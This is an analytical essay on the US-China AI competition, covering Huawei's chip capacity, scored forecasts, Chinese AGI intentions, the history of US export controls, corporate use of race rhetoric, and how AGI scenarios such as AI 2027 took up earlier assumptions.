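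Cottier and Bye, who work with Epoch AI, used satellite photographs to estimate how much power the site's computers could use. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the two counted the cooling units on each roof and worked out how much heat those units could remove. They left out one of the site's three zones because its roofs had too few cooling towers for AI. They looked for moving fans and water vapour to tell which buildings were running, and used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were inside.

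They estimated that Horinger had computing capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chips that researchers use as a common unit. Their 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. If their figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3 and 12 per cent of its capacity, so it is far smaller even at the top of that range. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which is still far less than Colossus 2 has now.

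One site may not represent a country, but Huawei's total output gives a similar picture. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. They also estimated that Huawei's best chip had about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Together, these estimates imply that Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expected Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

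Huawei's AI chips are weaker than Nvidia's mainly because its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the machines that print the densest circuits. Huawei is trying to compensate by making chips bigger, designing them for the less precise arithmetic that AI increasingly uses, and wiring thousands of them together. Its most ambitious plan is to stack layers of circuits, but the first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia reportedly plans to do the same with better layers. Huawei is also limited by a shortage of fast memory. Epoch AI expects that shortage to ease as Chinese production grows, after which the performance of each chip will hold Huawei back more.

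For China as a whole, the gap looks smaller. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cited Epoch estimates that the United States had about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 15 per cent, roughly a fivefold difference. This figure covers all the chips in use, including Nvidia chips in China, while the twenty-five-fold figure compares one year's output of two companies, one of which sells worldwide. But if Chinese companies have to rely more on Huawei, the twenty-five-fold figure is a better guide to the future.

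Huawei has still made progress. In June, James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that the team said it had used 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips for post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model after its main training. Post-training usually needs much less compute than the main training, so this doesn't show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for everything. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make.

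### Why the models are closer than the chips

China is months behind in models and years behind in chips. If compute alone decided who led, this would be very hard to explain.

Part of the answer is that methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two thirds every year. A company with a fifth of the leader's compute could then match a model about 18 months after the leader built it. Chinese companies have caught up faster than that, so something else must also be helping them. They may put a larger share of their chips into a single model, find more efficient methods, or save effort by following what the leaders have already shown to work.

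All three take skilled people, which is the best evidence that talent decides who leads, an answer Lee and the commission partly shared. In 2018 Ding counted 39,200 AI experts in China and 78,700 in the United States. Nearly half of those in the United States had over ten years' experience, compared with a quarter of those in China. By 2026 China led the world in AI publications, according to Caixin Global. Publications are a rough measure of skill, but a country without many good researchers could not have stayed within a few months of the frontier with so little hardware.

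So talent seems to explain how China keeps up, and a lack of chips explains why it has not overtaken the United States and cannot serve all of its customers. Consumer data explains little of either. Chinese executives seem to take the chip shortage seriously. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) described Chinese technology leaders trying to lower expectations.

### Robots and everyday use

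Lee's thesis holds up best where AI has to work in physical products. According to VentureBeat, he predicted in 2025 that China would lead in robots because of its supply chains, fast development and low costs, and he called the Chinese company Unitree the furthest ahead in affordable humanoid robots. Lee invests in Chinese companies, but the Stanford index also puts China ahead in robots. Manufacturers are doing the "hard, dirty, ugly work" that he described app developers doing in 2018.

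However, a country can sell many robots before they are very useful. According to Caixin's summary of the same index, robots have a success rate of only 12 per cent on real-world tasks. China leads in making robots cheaply and in large numbers. That lead will matter far more if someone in either country builds a model that can control them reliably.

In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding takes the opposite view, that China spreads new technology poorly. He cites its limited adoption of earlier information technology, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills. Lee himself says that Chinese companies dislike paying for software, which supports Ding. Their views are compatible if China is strong in consumer apps and manufacturing but weak in the ordinary offices, banks and hospitals where most people work.

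### The forecasts, scored

| Forecast | Due | Verdict in December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, 2017: China level with the United States after about five years, "possibly" | 2022 | Wrong | Every frontier model since 2023 was American, in data to the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) |
| Lee, 2018: China ahead in internet and perception AI, level in autonomous AI, behind in business AI | 2023 | Partly borne out | Right about business AI and broadly about robots; missed the language models |
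| RAND, 2025: Chinese models probably match American ones | End of 2025 | Wrong | DeepSeek's December model scored 145, Google's November model 154 (Epoch AI) |
| Commission, 2021: defence and intelligence agencies "AI-ready" | 2025 | Still open | The commissioners set no clear pass mark |
| Commission, 2021: China could lead the world in AI within a decade | About 2031 | Still open | China is months behind in models and years behind in chips |
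| Commission, 2021: an American chip lead of at least two generations | No date | Borne out so far | Huawei's best chip has half the performance of Nvidia's chip from two generations ago (Somala and Bye) |

Lee's forecast is the hardest to score, because he never said what a 60–40 balance consisted of. He was most clearly right about business AI, where he expected the United States to stay ahead and it did. In internet AI he expected a narrow Chinese lead, but the most important new consumer product of those five years was ChatGPT, and in 2024 he was still waiting for a Chinese equivalent. China's strength in robots fits his forecast for autonomous AI, but the evidence for it comes from 2025 and 2026, after his deadline. Lee also made an exception for a new breakthrough, and if language models count as one, it could be said that his forecast never applied.

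The commissioners' call for the Pentagon to be "AI-ready by 2025" was more a demand than a prediction. They gave the Pentagon a list of tasks, and it could do some of each without anybody agreeing that it was ready, so the passing of the date doesn't settle whether it met the demand.

The commission's ten-year warning applied only if trends stayed the same, and the United States has since made a large change by restricting China's access to chips. If China is still behind in 2031, the commissioners can say that the United States heeded their warning. Only a Chinese lead would give a clear result, and that looks unlikely given Somala and Bye's projection for Huawei, unless chips come to matter less or China finds another source of them.

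The forecast about chips largely described what had been true for years. ITIF (2024) quoted the semiconductor analyst G. Dan Hutcheson as saying that Chinese manufacturers had been two generations behind ten years earlier and five years earlier, and still were. But they were behind TSMC, a Taiwanese company, and Work's warning about Taiwan has never been tested.

### What each side would count as leading

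An article in American Affairs observed that people in the United States widely see the competition as a sprint to AGI. They would naturally judge leadership by who has the most capable model, and by that measure the United States leads by months. A commissioner would also consider chips, where the United States leads by years, and military use, which outsiders have little way of comparing.

China's 2017 plan measured leadership partly by the size of the AI industry and how widely its applications spread. Lee now measures it by how many people and places Chinese models reach. A Chinese official could therefore claim the lead by citing robots and downloadable models, and an American official could claim it by citing Claude and Colossus 2, and both would have their facts right. Ding would judge by which economy becomes more productive, which may take decades to find out.

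The measures also overlap, which national totals hide. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. When such a company runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips for an American customer, Lee can count it as Chinese coverage and RAND can count it as American compute, while most of the benefit may go to the customer.

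## Whether China was running the same race, and what the story did to US policy

Americans who see the competition as a sprint to AGI usually assume that China is sprinting too. The evidence is weak for the Chinese government and stronger for a few Chinese companies. American officials and executives have nevertheless used the idea of a race to argue for chip controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Some critics fear that doing so could push China into the race they describe.

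### What the Chinese government wants from AI

Chinese officials set no dated target for AGI in 2017, and their aims seem to have changed little since. Their most comprehensive recent plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Like the 2015 Internet+ initiative, AI+ is mainly meant to get many industries to use a technology. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems.

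The 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing released in March 2026, says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits the government to very little. The phrase is also ambiguous in Chinese. The usual term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so it can suggest software with uses in many industries rather than a machine that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Americans who read "AGI" in an English translation may therefore see a goal that the planners never set, although the planners could also have meant AGI in the American sense.

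The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the state newspaper *People's Daily*. Matt Sheehan, who had questioned Lee's claims about data, told Transformer that the AI+ plan closely matched how the Communist Party had imagined AI six years earlier. He thinks the party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

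The Chinese government's use of chips is better evidence of whether it has a secret AGI programme than its publications are, since it would not announce such a programme in a five-year plan. Transformer reported no concerted official move to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI in the American way would need. Such a project would also need very large data centres, and Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest, is far smaller than the biggest American one. The government could still link several smaller sites or rent chips abroad, so this evidence makes a secret programme less likely but does not rule it out.

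There are some signs of growing official interest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because officials feared that Americans might press them for secrets or detain them as bargaining chips. It also cites a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI and robotics announced by the state-owned Bank of China. Both are signs that Beijing considers AI valuable and its researchers worth protecting, which hardly anybody disputes, but not that it wants to reach AGI before the United States does.

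In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) concluded that China was not obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) had already accepted that people in the United States had begun to talk about a race to AGI, and that some believed it had started, but they did not think one was under way.

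### What Chinese companies and scientists want

There is a stronger case that China's companies are racing. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's has called it the company's primary objective. But these companies spend much less than the American ones. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. That comparison is a little unfair, because Zhipu is a start-up and Alibaba has far more money of its own. Still, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Chinese developers were mostly competing on other things, such as efficiency, adoption and robots. Lee, who invests in such companies, thinks most of them want profit.

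A company can also want AGI without its government wanting it. American companies announced the same goal years before Washington took much interest, and they compete mainly with one another. Beijing has more power over its companies than Washington has over its own, so Chinese officials could probably make Alibaba's goal a national one quickly if they wanted to. For now, the government is pushing companies towards selling AI to factories, hospitals and offices.

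Chinese scientists disagree about how to build AGI. Most people working on it in San Francisco expect to build it by training language models with more and more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is sceptical of this approach. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argue that true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world. If they are right, robots would matter more than giant data centres, and an American official who looked only for data centres could miss a serious Chinese effort. China's lack of centralised computing is therefore stronger evidence against an American-style AGI project than against other kinds.

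Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, gave a more practical reason for the difference. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so betting everything on computing power would make little sense for them. They have strong manufacturers, plenty of data from particular industries and many mid-level engineers, which are more useful for spreading AI than for inventing it. Lee made a similar argument in 2018. Defenders of the chip controls can use this argument to reply that China may not be racing partly because the United States has taken away the means.

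Sheehan's remark about the last six years is some evidence against that reply. At the start of that period, Chinese companies could still buy most American AI chips, and the party already thought of AI as a tool for its other goals. The controls may explain why Chinese laboratories are frugal, but they don't explain well what the government wants.

### How the chip controls came about

American officials had started to restrict China's access to chips before most of them had thought about AGI. In 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, so companies needed a licence to send it American technology. This did not work well. Companies replied that their goods did not ship from the United States and so were not American exports, according to Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS. He spoke to The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025), which drew on interviews with more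 than two dozen current and former officials.

The administration responded in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, under which Washington claims authority over goods made anywhere with American technology or know-how. This let it forbid the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to sell chips to Huawei, even though the chips never entered the United States. The administration also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List and pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China.

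Meanwhile, people outside the administration were working on how to use the same tools to keep an American lead in AI. Chris McGuire, who led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, said his colleagues had realised there was "a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain". At Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who ran the centre at the time, connects the commissioners, who wanted to win an AI race, with the Oxford researchers who feared one. According to Transformer, he researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford before working at the commission.

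By 2021 all five men had joined the Biden administration, where several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the controls. The rest happened in this order, according to The Wire China:

- **The transition, winter 2020–21:** incoming staff receive instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. They later extend the plan to AI chips.
- **December 2021:** at a Christmas party, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, asks why the United States should not do to Russia what it is planning to do to China.
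- **Early 2022:** President Biden approves the controls, having asked his staff to keep them narrow.
- **August 2022:** the speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visits Taiwan, and China fires missiles into the sea around the island. Officials tell Nvidia that it will need licences to export its A100 and H100 chips.
- **16 September:** Sullivan says that a lead of "a couple of generations" is no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".
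- **7 October:** the Commerce Department publishes the controls.

A former official said the Taiwan exercises had "clarified" the need to act quickly, but had not caused the export controls. Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, which was about to go into full production.

The commission clearly influenced this policy. McGuire had worked on its report, and the controls on equipment resembled what the commissioners had recommended. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to similar restrictions in January 2023, as the commissioners had hoped. But Biden's staff started work during the transition, before the commission submitted its final report. An administration that already wanted controls would naturally hire the people who knew how to write them, so the movement of staff is not enough to show that the commission's story about China changed anybody's mind.

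The administration also went well beyond the commission's advice. The commissioners had asked for a lead of two generations, which Sullivan now called insufficient. They had wanted to stop exports of advanced AI chips for uses that violate human rights, but the Commerce Department decided to refuse licences for China by default. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis said "one of the biggest surprises" was that American companies would not sell China AI chips at all.

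AGI's role in the decision is less clear. Transformer reported that concern about AGI partly drove the Biden administration's strategy, along with the belief that the first country to reach it would gain irreversible dominance. Matheny's background makes this plausible for some of the staff. But Biden approved the controls months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and according to the same article, concern about AGI grew among senior officials after that release. The commissioners had thought AGI was decades away. Concern about AGI is therefore a better explanation for what the administration did from 2023 onwards than for the original decision.

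### Two presidents, one story, opposite policies

After ChatGPT's release, three ideas became popular in Washington policy circles: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, was sceptical of the last idea but said that learning the term "decisive strategic advantage" had helped them make more sense of Silicon Valley's views on AI. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that all their background conversations with Biden's senior officials came back to China.

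The administration kept tightening the rules. In October 2023 it banned the A800 and H800, chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules so that it could sell them to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department had proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equivalent to the A800, but the White House and three other departments refused. In December 2024 the administration restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. In its last days it published a complicated system for controlling sales of AI chips worldwide.

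The most direct call for a race to AGI came from a different congressional body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In its 2024 report, the commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) thought that the view behind this recommendation was gaining influence but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much. Most politicians still wanted a general technological advantage over China rather than a crash programme to build AGI.

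President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and kept the language of the race. In July his administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But some of his advisers did not expect AGI soon. One, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and mistaken, according to Transformer. David Sacks, then Trump's main adviser on AI, said that winning meant the world would run on American technology instead of China's, a definition under which selling chips to China can be a way to win.

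In August 2025 the administration reversed its own ban on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. It later allowed sales of the much more powerful H200. Some former officials told The Wire China that the August deals did not reflect a strategy, because the administration had lost most of the staff who understood export controls and the president was making deals himself. Rendall and colleagues took the H200 sales as a sign that the United States was not racing consistently either.

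The Biden administration cut off chip sales to China because, its officials said, America had to stay ahead, while Trump's officials argued that America had to win and allowed some sales. Race talk may have made both policies easier to defend, but it cannot explain the choice between them, which depended on what each administration thought the US would gain by winning and on who had the president's attention.

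### How companies used the story

American executives were telling officials about a race with China years before most politicians had heard of AGI. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China "was just being used as a sales pitch", and nothing in China's 2017 AI plan supports it.

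Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim studied this use of the story in *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper dated 28 April 2026. They traced how technology companies had used the idea of a race with China, and which policies the companies were seeking. The article in Transformer, by one of the four, draws on the paper and includes these cases:

| Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
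|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | Limits on fields such as face recognition would make Americans "fall behind Chinese competitors" | Light regulation, after a scandal over Facebook's data |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| A campaign funded by Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI" | The defeat of a California bill, SB 1047 |
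| OpenAI, 2025 | China had to lose, a point it tied to every proposal | More data centres and looser copyright rules |
| Anthropic | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first | Tighter export controls |
| Nvidia | America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" | Looser export controls |

Anthropic and Nvidia, in the last two rows, each said that its preferred policy would help America win, and each policy would also help the company. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, who would benefit from better chips, and Nvidia would like to sell them those chips. Officials therefore cannot treat either company's warnings about China as independent evidence, though both companies may be sincere and may be right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written at length about why he wants democracies to stay ahead.

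Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues also described two networks with influence in Washington. The one under Biden included Schmidt, the think tanks CSET and RAND, and the foundation Open Philanthropy, which funded both think tanks. The one under Trump included Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and people close to the investor Peter Thiel. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer. The article discloses this and criticises a network that includes the funder, so the funding is not an obvious reason to doubt it.

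These cases are good evidence that companies used the story, but weaker evidence that it worked. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022 and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, but the Pentagon might have bought their products anyway. To find out, someone would have to compare similar requests with and without the warning about China, or ask officials to explain their decisions.

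Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, used a narrower and more systematic method. She analysed recordings of all six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, totalling 15 hours and featuring 21 witnesses, most of whom represented the technology industry. Leach found that participants used their accounts of what AI would do to argue for particular kinds of regulation, and presented the alternatives as anything from infeasible to anti-American. This is evidence of what senators heard, but it doesn't show what they would have done otherwise.

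The story also clearly failed in at least one case. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in 2025, but Congress did not enact it (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The ban's failure shows that Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, exaggerated in telling Transformer that people in Washington can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

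Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepted for the sake of argument that there was an AI race and asked whether deregulation would help the United States win it. He thought it would help only if it produced a lasting lead, and noted that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had fallen from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He thought an advantage of a few months was not worth giving up safety rules. Scores on public models can understate a lead, but his conclusion would still hold if the real lead were under a year, unless AI research speeds up so much that a few months become decisive.

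### Ó hÉigeartaigh's "dangerous fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave had warned about talk of an AI race in 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh made his case more strongly in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Amadori and colleagues quote at length. He argued that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win", and that people in China mostly do not describe AI as a contest for global dominance. In his view, the race to AGI was mainly between American companies. Many of those who warned about China would gain from investment or looser rules if others believed them.

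He also worried about people acting on different ideas of what was at stake. Some American officials might push for superintelligence to gain a permanent advantage, while others thought they were supporting an ordinary but important technology. He asked whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held very different ideas of what nuclear weapons could do. A Chinese official who thinks of AI as something like electricity might not understand why an American sees a new data centre as a threat.

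Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it plausible that AI would at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power. This limits what he can call a fiction. If such an advantage is possible, an American official has reason to worry about China even if China isn't seeking it now, because it could start later. His argument is much stronger as a claim about what China's leaders want now than as a reason to think nothing is at stake.

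Other critics have focused more on the story's consequences. In June 2026 the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* announced a collection of essays against the idea of a zero-sum contest between two superpowers. Its contributors warned that the idea's power lay less in its accuracy than in its ability to become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

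### The military case for the controls

The officials who imposed the chip controls have a good reply based on the military uses of AI. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department bureau in charge of the controls, said that AI would drive future military operations through autonomous weapons, faster command and better logistics. He had earlier bought equipment for the Pentagon, and compared access to the best chips with having better radar. "We never put U.S. forces into a fair fight", he said. On this view, China's army is a danger whether or not its government is pursuing AGI or trying to win a race, and the United States would be foolish to supply it with advanced chips.

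Estevez did not expect the controls to leave China far behind. He said that Chinese engineers were very good, that the controls would become less useful over time, and that the aim was to keep the gap as big as possible while American companies moved ahead. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo gave some support for the military motive, telling The Wire China that Japan had joined mainly to stop China from developing military AI. He added that Japan was obviously following the Americans and could accept losing Chinese sales but not a conflict with Washington.

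Chhabra, who now leads national security policy at Anthropic, still argues that the United States has to keep its advantage, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He helped design the controls and works for a company that favours them, so his support is not surprising. An article for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, judged that the administration got the scope, scale and timing right, despite some flaws.

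The main weakness of the military case for the controls is that they cover far more than the military. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) agreed that American companies should not sell advanced AI technology to China's armed forces, but called cutting them off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Nvidia said that its chips were no more of a security threat than airliners and pickup trucks, though those do not train software for drone swarms. A ban on all Chinese buyers makes sense only if the army could get chips, or the models trained on them, from civilian companies. The 2017 plan called for that kind of sharing between civilian laboratories and the armed forces, so the worry is reasonable. Intelligence agencies have to judge how much sharing takes place, and outsiders can't easily check their answer.

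### Did the story make itself true?

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. Rendall and colleagues think this could happen with AI, since China may feel compelled to race if the American story that it is already racing takes hold. Five things would have to happen in turn, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

| Step | Evidence by late 2026 |
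|---|---|
| China is not trying to reach AGI first | Fairly good, from its plans and its use of chips |
| American leaders believe that it is | Good for some of them, mostly after 2022 |
| This belief leads them to act against China | Partial, because they also had military reasons |
| Chinese leaders decide that they have to race | A few remarks and indirect signs |
| China starts a state effort to reach AGI first | None in public |

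The fourth step matters most, but there is little evidence for it. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by saying the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. That is one person's remark, but it describes how the prophecy would work, with American talk of a race weakening the Chinese officials and scientists who favour caution.

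China's retaliation is harder to interpret. The Wire China reported that the 2022 chip controls set off a cycle in which China restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and magnets. Estevez denied that the chip controls had caused the rare earth restrictions and blamed American tariffs, though he thought China had learned from watching the United States use chokepoints. He has an interest in blaming the tariffs, but even if he is wrong, a government could restrict minerals to fight a trade war without caring about AGI.

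The prophecy is more convincing for chips. Many people say the controls pushed China to make its own. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* replied that two years before Trump first took office, China had already announced more than $100 billion in subsidies to replace American and allied chips. It also acknowledged that China "doubled down" after Trump's trade war and his sanctions on the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. So American pressure seems to have strengthened an existing policy. Estevez went further and said that nothing the United States did would have changed China's course, which is difficult to reconcile with China's response to the trade war and sanctions.

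Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* described a "snowball effect", in which tougher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. Paul Triolo, who helped translate the 2017 plan, warned in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the American approach could trigger a conflict and prevent a global agreement on AI safety. Both describe a rivalry that could worsen without either government starting a programme to build AGI.

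If China did start an AGI programme after Americans began talking about a race, the timing alone would not prove that the talk had caused it. Both governments can see how quickly AI is improving, and China's leaders might pursue AGI because the technology impressed them, as AlphaGo seems to have done in 2016. Stronger evidence would be a sudden decision to pool the country's chips soon after an American programme began, along with records in which Chinese officials gave that programme as their reason. Outsiders might notice the pooling within months but could wait decades for the records.

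In 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leading the US side. At about the same time, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

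## Which assumptions the AGI scenarios of 2024 and 2025 took over

While officials in Washington argued about chips, people in and around the AI industry published accounts of how the race might end. An AGI scenario is a published narrative or forecast of how AGI arrives and what states and companies then do. Four works took the race frame in this direction:

- **June 2024:** Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness*, a book-length argument that AGI could arrive by 2027 and that the United States has to reach superintelligence before China.
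- **October 2024:** Dario Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that powerful AI could do.
- **March 2025:** Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, an argument about how states could deter one another from using AI to dominate the world.
- **April 2025:** Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story with two endings.

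Only *AI 2027* is a narrative. Kokotajlo and colleagues meant it as a forecast, not a recommendation, and tested their ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises, which they compared to the US military's simulations of a war over Taiwan. A story has to include particular events, which an argument can avoid, so it will be wrong about many of them. But its writers also have to decide what each government would do next, which makes their assumptions easier to find.

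*AI 2027* had a direct forerunner in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo published in August 2021 and put less work into. *AI 2027* credits it with four correct predictions, made more than a year before ChatGPT: models that reason in writing before they answer, more computing power for each answer, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping controls on chip exports. He and his colleagues acknowledge that it also got many things wrong. Washington imposed the chip controls 14 months after the scenario was published. The security commission had recommended tighter controls in March 2021, so Kokotajlo may have been extending a public debate, but the dates don't show that he had read the commission's report.

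### What counts as inheritance

A citation, a shared author or an acknowledged influence is evidence that a later work took an assumption from an earlier one. Resemblance alone is not, because two writers can reach the same idea separately, especially if they read the same news.

Several links pass this test. Schmidt had chaired the security commission, and Hendrycks had co-written *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Kokotajlo had argued in 2019 that even gradual progress could lead to what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, and one of Kokotajlo's co-authors uses the same term in a summary, *Introducing AI 2027*. The notes to *AI 2027* cite Aschenbrenner's chapter on laboratory security, Amodei's essay, *Superintelligence Strategy* and a 2019 paper from Bostrom's institute on the balance between attack and defence.

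The evidence that Amodei drew on the earlier works is weaker. He wants democracies to gain and keep a lead in AI together. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, both Amodei and RAND call this strategy the "entente". Jason Matheny, who became RAND's president in 2022, had worked at both the commission and Bostrom's institute. The shared term and Matheny's career make this influence plausible but don't prove it.

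A citation shows that a writer knew a work, but not whether they agreed with it. In *AI 2027*, the fictional president chooses a strategy of "We win, they lose", a slogan credited in a note to the investor Marc Andreessen. But Kokotajlo and colleagues say they do not endorse many of their characters' choices.

| Assumption | Earlier source | Later version | What changed | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
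| Only two players count | Hogarth; the commission | *AI 2027*: "twin arms races" against China and American competitors | Rivalry between American companies also matters | Resemblance |
| The first to arrive gains lasting power | Bostrom | Aschenbrenner: "complete dominance" | A possibility became a prediction | Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, for *AI 2027*; otherwise resemblance |
| China follows by theft | The commission | *AI 2027*: "China Steals Agent-2" | Spies take a finished model as well as know-how | *AI 2027* cites Aschenbrenner; resemblance to the commission |
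| Chips and Taiwan are the choke point | The commission | *AI 2027*: Taiwan's TSMC makes "more than 80% of American AI chips" | Aschenbrenner expects electricity to matter more | Resemblance |
| States take charge of laboratories | Dafoe | Aschenbrenner: "before long, The Project will be on" | A question became an event | Resemblance |
| A bigger lead buys safety | Armstrong and colleagues; Bostrom | Aschenbrenner: "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" | The rival's hostility dropped out | Resemblance |
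| Miscalculation leads to war | *2034*; the commission; Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues: AI could "raise the odds of great-power conflict" | Deliberate sabotage joined the accidents | Schmidt, for the commission |
| Democracy is at stake | The commission | Aschenbrenner: "whether freedom and democracy can survive" | The danger became permanent dictatorship | Resemblance |
| User data decides who leads | Lee | *AI 2027*: AI produces much of its own training data | Dropped | None |
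| Job losses are the real crisis | Lee | *AI 2027*: a political problem for the White House | Shrank | Resemblance |
| Washington should hold regular talks with Beijing | The commission | Aschenbrenner: a safety treaty is "fanciful" | Shrank | None |
| This is not a race to the Moon | The commission | *AI 2027*: superintelligence by December 2027 | Mostly dropped | None |
| Are close races really more dangerous? | Dafoe | Aschenbrenner: the greatest risks come in "a tight race" | A question became a premise | Resemblance |

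### Two players and a lasting prize

*AI 2027* follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Other American companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain. Russia tries to steal the best model but starts too late. OpenBrain keeps the British government uninformed, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. By August 2027 American companies have 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, China has 10 per cent and everybody else has 20 per cent. Hogarth had narrowed the field to two countries because the big companies were there, whereas in *AI 2027* the other countries have too few chips to matter.

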